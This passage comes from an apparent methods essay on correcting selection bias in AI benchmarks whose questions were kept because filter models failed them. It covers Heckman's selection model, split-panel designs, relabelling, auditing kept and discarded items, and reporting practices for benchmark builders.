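Odds ratios are easier to recover than success rates. Bareinboim and Pearl note that the odds ratio between a trait and a result can be recovered if selection is independent of the trait given the result, or of the result given the trait. Case-control sampling meets the first condition because the chance of keeping an attempt depends only on whether it succeeded. A failure screen generally meets neither condition when researchers study a new model, because the filter model's result depends on both the trait and other causes of the new model's result.

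Sometimes holding another recorded variable fixed is enough to correct for selection. Early studies overestimated the effect of estrogen on cancer of the womb lining. Researchers suspected that estrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to their doctors, and that women who took estrogen were therefore overrepresented among the recorded cases. If so, comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the odds ratio between estrogen and cancer.

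### Heckman's selection model

Economists often observe an outcome only for a selected group, such as wages for people who have jobs. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed a correction and applied it to women's labor supply. In the model, the outcome and a hidden score that determines selection are each a linear function of recorded traits plus a normally distributed error. A case enters the data if its score is above zero. The errors can be correlated, so the model allows selection to depend on the outcome even after accounting for the recorded traits.

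The analyst first estimates each case's chance of selection, using data on both selected and unselected cases. The analyst then uses this estimate to calculate the inverse Mills ratio, which is larger for cases that were less likely to be selected. Adding this ratio to the outcome regression as a variable removes the bias if the assumptions hold.

*Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the analyst also needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, and must know its value for every case. The analyst can test from the data whether the variable affects selection, but not whether it has some other connection to the outcome.

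A benchmark builder could create such a variable by randomly giving the filter model one attempt at some questions and eight at others, which changes which questions survive but not how a new model answers them. However, right-or-wrong results are not normally distributed, so Heckman's original model suits continuous scores better. Gkatzionis and colleagues describe an extension for yes-or-no outcomes. The extension assumes that the difference between observed and missing outcomes does not depend on the selection variable. That could be false here, because surviving and discarded questions may differ more after eight attempts than after one.

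In their simulations, both methods reduced selection bias but sometimes gave very imprecise estimates. A builder who still has the discarded questions can avoid all these assumptions by scoring new models on a random sample of those questions.

### Design remedies

Builders can also reduce the problem when they design a benchmark. A larger panel reduces each member's own-vote penalty, and a more varied one reduces the disadvantage for any single model line, though Li did not test whether a varied panel produces a better ranking. Neither change corrects wrong answer keys or restores the questions that the panel removed.

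A benchmark builder can also select questions with models from half of the developers and score models from the other half, as Zheng and Yang did. This removes a model's own vote from its score, but Li notes that some of the effect may remain through related models from other developers. For example, a small company's descendant of Llama could face questions that Llama helped select. Dividing models by lineage instead of developer would prevent this for known relatives. To score every model, the builder would have to repeat the process with the halves swapped, and the two groups would then face different questions.

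Relabelling the survivors corrects their answer keys, and the survivors are an efficient place to look for errors. Guo compared the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong with an equal share of images chosen by ranking them on the classifiers' average confidence in the label. The first group had slightly more wrong labels (61% against 58%), so selecting images that every classifier got wrong worked about as well as a method designed to find errors. Guo's verified images show that a relabelled set can still be hard. But relabelling doesn't remove the filter models' disadvantage on correctly labelled items or make the set representative.

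Guo recommends that builders first run their screen on an image collection that people have already relabelled and report the error rate among the images it keeps. Model developers should then report accuracy on corrected labels alongside the original score. Maintainers of failure-screened benchmarks should publish corrected answers, allowing several per image where appropriate.

Auditors should check some passes as well as failures. In the earlier hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, auditing only the failures missed 5 faulty questions among the 65 passes and gave a corrected score of 76.5% instead of 75%. If the auditors also check a random fifth of the passes, or 13 questions, they will find one faulty question on average. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 5 faulty passes and a corrected score of 60/80, or 75%. With so few questions, they could easily find none or two, so a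 small benchmark may need a full audit.

Releasing the discarded items and the panel's votes would let other researchers make most of these corrections. But public questions can end up in training data, and some red-team attempts contain private or dangerous information. A builder could instead keep the discarded items private and score new models on them, or publish only the votes and recorded traits, which would be enough to calculate selection factors and the composition of the pool.

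If scoring every discarded item is too expensive, scoring a random sample may be enough to settle a comparison between two models. The sample has to rule out a change larger than Li's break-even threshold. In the earlier example of a 5-point lead on BigCodeBench-Hard, that change is a lead of more than 0.75 points for the other model on the 992 discarded tasks. If the two models get different results on a fifth of those tasks, a random sample of 200 measures the gap to within about 5.5 points. It would therefore confirm the original order only if the original leader was also ahead by about 5 points in the sample.

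Li points to existing methods that choose which items to check so that fewer are needed to compare two models. Both models must be able to score the sampled items, but some recommendation systems can't score products they never saw in training.

Reporting the filter models separately from the others takes almost no extra work. It doesn't correct their scores, but it lets readers know not to compare them directly with those of models that took no part in the filtering. Li recommends that benchmark developers also name the panel members and their model lines, explain the rule and how it treats ties, and release the votes on each item. Developers should also state whether the scored answers are the same ones used as votes.

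### Tests that are meant to be hard

Some claims based on a filtered benchmark need no correction for selection. Its builder may want it to be hard rather than representative, and if the target population is the kept set itself, a model's average on that set needs no weighting. A set of verified questions that models failed can show that a new model still makes certain mistakes, or that a developer has fixed them. It can also show which of two models does better on those questions, as long as neither is a filter model or related to one.

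The answer doesn't justify keeping wrong answer keys. Guo says these benchmarks work on the assumption that an image is hard if classifiers persistently fail on it, but every classifier can fail on a mislabelled photograph of an ordinary dog that isn't hard to recognize. The answer also doesn't help with a comparison that includes the model used to filter the questions, even if every question is sound and difficult.

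Claims that go beyond the items kept after filtering need more evidence. These include claims about a model's overall ability, the usual benefit of a prompting method, and how question writers combine traits.

Builders can also make a test hard without using model failures, by choosing questions that have many steps or take experts a long time. If they select only on recorded traits, an analyst can recover the success rate for each combination of those traits, according to Bareinboim and colleagues' condition. This selection can still create false trade-offs between the traits, but the analyst can adjust for them. However, current models may find many of these questions easy, and the builder will have paid experts to write questions that don't separate the best models.
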